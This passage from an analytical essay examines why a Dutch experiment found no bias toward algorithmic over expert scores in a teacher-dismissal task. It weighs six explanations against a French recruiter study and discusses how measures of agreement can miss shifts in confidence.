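Researchers could give the decision consequences by using anonymised records of real former employees whose later performance they know. Half of the participants would earn a bonus for keeping the better performers, and the scores would be attributed to an algorithm or to experts as before. A bonus makes mistakes expensive, though it does not reproduce the discomfort of dismissing a colleague. Asking participants to explain the decision to someone playing the teacher would come closer.

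### Do the explanations fit the French result?

French recruiters followed a wrong algorithm more than a wrong expert, so a good explanation of the Dutch result should also involve something that was different in France. The table compares the two tasks on each point.

| Possible reason for no bias in the Dutch task | Situation in the French task | Fits more reliance on the wrong algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
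| The conflict was in plain view | Recruiters had to find it by comparing résumés | Partly |
| Both scores had the same stated accuracy | No accuracy stated for either adviser | Yes |
| Participants had little experience of good algorithms | Most recruiters had never used such a system | No |
| Judging people seems like human work | Recruiters judged people too | No, unless matching résumés seems mechanical |
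| Participants had information the score might have missed | Recruiters and both advisers had the same résumés | Explains more reliance on advice, but not on the algorithm in particular |
| The decision had no consequences | It had none in France either | No |

Inexperience and the lack of consequences are the weakest explanations, because both were also present in France. The lower trust among recruiters who had used such software is also hard to reconcile with the prediction that familiarity increases deference.

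The best explanation is that recruiters were not given accuracy figures, so they could assume that the algorithm was more accurate than the expert. But that assumption should also have made them follow the algorithm more when it was right, and they did not.

The effort of finding the conflict is a weaker explanation here than it first appears. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux asked recruiters to identify differences between the two résumés before choosing, and kept only those who passed the attention checks. The recruiters had therefore looked at the contrary evidence, unlike a student who never checked a gauge. They may still have found it hard to weigh, but that would have made them more inclined to follow the expert's advice too.

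None of the six explanations accounts for the French pattern on its own, which is some reason to suspect the simpler explanation that the two advisers' recommendations came in different formats.

### Was the bias absent or only undetected?

If the conflict was too obvious, the stated accuracy too equal or the participants too inexperienced, the finding that citizens treated the two sources alike is correct for those conditions. Its relevance to an employer depends on how similar the employer's conditions are. A principal who sees a ranked list of scores on a dashboard, with the evaluations in another folder and 40 decisions to make by Friday, works in conditions more like those of a pilot in a cockpit than those of the Dutch participants. If a bias towards algorithms was instead cancelled out by an opposing bias, it would still exist and could reappear when the task seemed less human.

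The bias may also have been present but undetected. So few citizens followed either score that the experiments could easily have missed a modest source effect, and a choice between three teachers is a blunt measure of influence. Agudo and colleagues let participants rate a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low, so people could move away from the right answer without agreeing with the AI. Of the 74 people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment, 49 were right at first. After they saw it, only 10 agreed with the AI, but the number giving the right answer fell to 32. The other 32 must have chosen "medium".

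A measure that counted only agreement with the AI would have missed most of that movement. The Dutch measure has the same limitation. It counts participants as uninfluenced if they dismissed someone else, even if their confidence in the teacher dropped sharply after they read that an algorithm gave her a 4. Asking participants to rate how well each teacher is likely to perform would detect such changes.

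An average near zero can also result when people lean in opposite directions. In Skitka's aircraft scenario, the students as a group had no preference, but their individual scores clustered around −0.33 and 0.33 because some regularly favoured the gauges and others the computer. The Dutch citizens may have been divided in the same way, but each made only one decision about scores from one source, so the data cannot show whether they were. Such a division would matter to an employer because a single manager usually makes the decision about a contract. Testing for it would require an experiment in which each participant makes a long series of decisions, with half of the scores attributed to the algorithm and the rest to the consultants.
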